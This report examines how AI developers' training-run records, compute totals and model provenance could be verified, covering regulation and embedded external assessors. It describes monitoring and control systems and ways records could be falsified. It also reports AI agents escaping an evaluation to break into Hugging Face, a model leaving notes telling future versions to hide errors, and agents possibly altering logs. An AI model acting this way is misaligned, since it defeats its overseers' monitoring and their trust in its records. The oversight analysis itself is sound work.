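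Behaviour can drift in the same way. If a rule lets the rate of refusing harmful requests fall by up to five percentage points per update, six updates that each lower it by four points could take it from 98% to 74%. If the limit applied instead to the total fall since the last fully checked model, the second update would already break it. Anthropic's current policy uses this kind of baseline, comparing a new model with those whose risks the company has analysed, not with the previous release. Its regular reports also limit how long small changes can go unexamined.

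A developer could instead divide the work among parallel branches. Three branches that each add 20% to Run A's compute would stay below a one-third limit, but merging them would produce a model trained with 60% more compute than Run A. The trigger therefore needs to count the combined compute of every distinct run since the last full check, including runs on merged branches. A calendar deadline is still useful for changes that nobody thought to measure.

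Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this by regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They argue against rules based on a model's characteristics because such rules soon become outdated, and because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. Under such a law, the example developer would have the same duties whether or not Run B created a new model. But a customer who wants to know whether this checkpoint came from monitored training would still need a record of the runs and checkpoints it came from. The law also might not cover a small company that modified the checkpoint.

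### Tests for undeclared parents

All these rules depend on the developer naming a model's parents. If the developer leaves one out, a verifier may be able to find evidence of it in the model's weights or outputs.

Two models that started from different random weights should not resemble each other in the detailed arrangement of their weights, even if they trained on the same text. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* and correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models. Reordering a model's internal units leaves its answers unchanged but makes simple comparisons of weights fail, so they also developed a test that first matches up units with similar activity. This second test could also find the parts of one model that came from another.

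A verifier that can only send questions to the models can test whether one descends from another by checking whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models the test flagged, 90–95% were descendants, and it found 80–90% of all descendants. The share of false accusations would be larger in a population with few undeclared descendants. Extensive further training can also weaken the resemblance, and two unrelated models may answer alike because they learned from the same public text.

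A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret such evidence. A group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B in how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. The group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's research lab denied that it had continued training another company's model, though it said it had used some open-source code. A high correlation can't settle such a dispute unless investigators know how often independently trained models of similar design score as high. Signed records from the start of Pangu's training would have been much stronger evidence for either side.

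### Distillation from another company's model

Tests on weights are little help in detecting whether one model was trained on the answers of another company's model. The first model may have started from its own random weights, so the two need not share any. Similar outputs might suggest a connection, but they could also arise because the first model's training data included public text generated by the second.

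The usual records also fail when one company distills another's model. The student's developer doesn't know how the teacher was trained, so it can't show that the teacher's data passed a filter or that anyone monitored its reinforcement learning. The teacher's developer has a log of the questions and answers but may not know who sent the questions or which run used the answers. If both companies agree to the distillation, matching signatures could link their records, but a company that breaks the teacher's terms of use has good reason not to sign.

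The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. They may be right about the method, but their defence doesn't fill the gap in a student model's training history. An accusation doesn't fill it either, unless it identifies which answers went into which training run.

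Estimates of how much distillation matters often include the effects of other practices. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. But following closely also includes adopting proven efficiency improvements, buying the same training tasks and stealing secrets, and the article criticizes the loose use of "distillation" for very different things. A record of datasets and checkpoints could capture purchased tasks or a teacher model's answers, but it would not easily capture an idea that an engineer read about in a blog post.

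If a verifier finds that a student model learned from an outside model with no available history, the register should list an unknown parent. The student's developer could still prove how it screened the outside model's answers and monitored its own training run, and evaluators could still test the student. But neither the developer nor anyone who later built on the student could claim that all the training behind their model followed the procedure.

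## Who checks the accounts today

A compliance record constrains a developer only if somebody outside the company can demand it and penalise a false one. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give public authorities part of that power. None of them requires a record for each run or checkpoint, or requires a developer to show that its declared uses account for all the compute it had. Most of what outsiders know about individual runs comes from the companies' own statements and from assessors the companies invited.

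### Reporting duties and penalties

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's |
| Who receives reports | European Commission | The state's Office of Emergency Services and the public | A new office in the Department of Financial Services and the public |
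| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Record for each run or checkpoint | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Reconciliation of total compute | Not required | Not required | Not required |

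Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before the run ends. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for each model and hand it over on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the number of parameters, how the provider obtained and filtered the data, the training compute, the training time and the energy used.

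The developer could meet the compute requirement for the model from Runs A and B by reporting a single total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would not have to list the runs behind that total or say which of them it had monitored. Run C would need documentation only if the developer put Run C's model on the market too. The 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours would not appear anywhere.

Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the scheduler's logs or a list of Run B's checkpoints. But the Commission has to know what to ask for, and the Act doesn't oblige developers to keep logs that account for a whole cluster. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such a request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the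 maximum fine is €300 million.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Because developers must follow their frameworks, the law could indirectly create duties for individual training runs. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor every reinforcement learning run, skipping one would be a violation, but the developer can avoid that duty by promising less.

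California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of some safety procedures. The example model is below the state's threshold, but it would reach it if Runs A and B were about four times as large. Monitoring Run B would then take about 3.3 million chip-hours, or roughly $6.5 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Several violations or a loss of customers would cost the developer more, but one fine alone would not make cheating unprofitable.

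New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations. It requires no new kind of record.

Lawsuits may uncover records that these reporting duties don't cover. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general saying that a hacking incident in July was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The state could seek internal logs as evidence in such a case, but only after something had gone wrong.

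In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advised the US government to prepare to require reports on training runs above a certain size. This would come closer to run-by-run reporting, but it would not cover the many smaller runs in which a developer could hide work.

### What developers disclose about coverage

Coverage means the share of runs that a procedure reaches. OpenAI has disclosed more about coverage since July 2026, when its agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. In a three-week test that began later that month, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, METR reported in October.

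On 29 October OpenAI described much wider monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model uses tools. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads.

If the example model were capable enough, "every reinforcement learning run" would include Run B. It would not include Run A, which is pretraining, or Run C if those experiments used weaker models. OpenAI decides which models are capable enough. Because the statement refers to runs rather than compute, an outsider can't tell what share of the company's compute it covers.

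The outside researchers did estimate a percentage for a different activity, the company's internal use of AI agents. They estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Although these researchers had far more access than most outsiders, their range is too wide for a verifier to tell whether coverage was above 90%.

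"Monitored" also needs a definition. OpenAI's system first applies probes that use little compute to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the cases the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. Suppose Run B produced 100 million attempts and the probes flagged 1 million. The second model would review about 6 million, so the probes would cover 100% of the run and the second model about 6%.

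The random 5% still helps catch repeated misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 59 separate attempts and the probes missed all of them, the chance that at least one reached the reviewer would be 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If the company recorded the hash of the checkpoint reviewed each time, the reviews could provide a compliance record for specific checkpoints. But the bodies that may oversee the decisions belong to the company or to the foundation behind it.

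Anthropic has mostly disclosed exceptions. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the company's August 2026 risk report also has sections on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A developer that wanted only to look good would not have published these. But a list of known exceptions doesn't show how many runs the company checked to find them.

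In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web. METR published an external review of the section supporting that estimate on 20 October, and an external review of the section on automated research and development on 5 November.

This kind of review depends on what the company supplies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. METR said the practices used in that review would not have been robust to a developer trying to game it.

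### What embedded assessors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders longer and deeper access. Six METR employees have offices and equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, which differ between organisations.

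| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models try to subvert safeguards | As above, and findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
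| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations after pretraining | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

None of the OpenAI assessors can see the whole account. METR may choose what to investigate within the largest reinforcement learning run, and can sample its checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records. In the example cluster, that would be Run B, which accounts for 5.0 of the 21.6 million chip-hours, so METR would learn a lot about that run but nothing about Run C or the unexplained hours. The largest run is a sensible choice for studying dangerous behaviour but a poor one for finding false records, since a developer would probably hide unmonitored work in a smaller run. The developer also knows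 in advance which run the assessor will examine, so the formula for random sampling doesn't apply.

Apollo's access is broader in some respects. Its six researchers will have four months, and can examine training code, datasets, rewards and intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 may partly check this, because it is supposed to cover how evaluation results affect release decisions.

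At Anthropic, METR could probably ask about any run. But to check the total, it would need the scheduler's logs, a complete list of chips, and permission to use them for that purpose. Anthropic has also put model architecture off limits. If that includes parameter counts, METR can't use the parameter-based formula to check the company's figures for training compute. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An auditor looking for false figures should not need the company's approval to see the information needed to check them.

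Time is another limit. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to study events that mostly took place within a single week. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the company first offered two days, and that the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Three people could not read the records of 90 days of work on 10,000 chips, so those records would need to be in a form that software can reconcile automatically.

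The right to describe redactions is almost as important as the right to publish. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, without revealing what they cover. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. By contrast, the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in July gave the company a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under those terms, readers can't tell whether the most damaging findings were removed.

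### Who chooses the auditor

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them and could decline to renew the arrangement. An assessor that wants the arrangement renewed has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is harder to describe as an audit. Mowshowitz likens it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make models safer, but a contractor's word is weak evidence that the company's accounts are accurate.

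Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The EU already has an alternative in Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. It is less clear what access companies should offer voluntarily. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means.

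### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can expose false records that reconciliation misses, such as hours of Run B logged as monitored while the monitor was off. The engineers who ran the job might know it was off, so an assessor could ask several of them separately when the monitor was on and compare their answers with the log.

This works much less well if the company picks the interviewees. Suppose 50 people worked on Run B and five of them knew about the gap. Ten people chosen at random would include at least one of the five about 69% of the time. If the company chose the ten, it could leave out all five.

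Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a false log would therefore lose anonymity at the start. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems missing from the official record.

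OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. If it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The day before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, METR proposed going further by having developers allow private interviews with staff.

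Employees can also go to the authorities. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A cluster engineer who noticed 0.6 million missing chip-hours might not be among those staff, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

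Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything the company hasn't cleared. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned before criticising the company's safety culture in public, though he may not have had to. Robinson did not allege false records, but people in that position would be among the first to notice them.

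Interviews with staff can't reveal problems that staff don't know about. UA.News reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. If an AI agent with access to the logs altered them unnoticed, every employee could sincerely tell an interviewer that the records were correct. Partly for this reason, METR recommends treating the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

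### The confidentiality objection

Companies have secrets to protect, and an assessor who works with several developers could carry a training method from one to another, even unintentionally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, and says that some safety information could help malicious actors.

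Physical and organisational barriers partly address this objection. In the July test at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building. At Anthropic, even METR staff who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR restricts which software its computers can run and lets researchers see only transcripts from models they have permission to study (METR, 2026). These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

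Withholding records also limits what outside assessors can check. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo argues that a fully independent assessment needs employee-level access to all relevant data and logs, in case a developer tries to hide something unfavourable. The same article cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, who says that without the training data, an outsider can't tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

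The objection is also stronger for some records than for others. A competitor could save months of work by learning a model's architecture, but would gain little from learning what percentage of chip-hours the developer can't explain. An assessor with access to the full accounts could publish that 2.8% of chip-hours were unexplained, name the procedures that covered the rest, and keep the size of the cluster secret.
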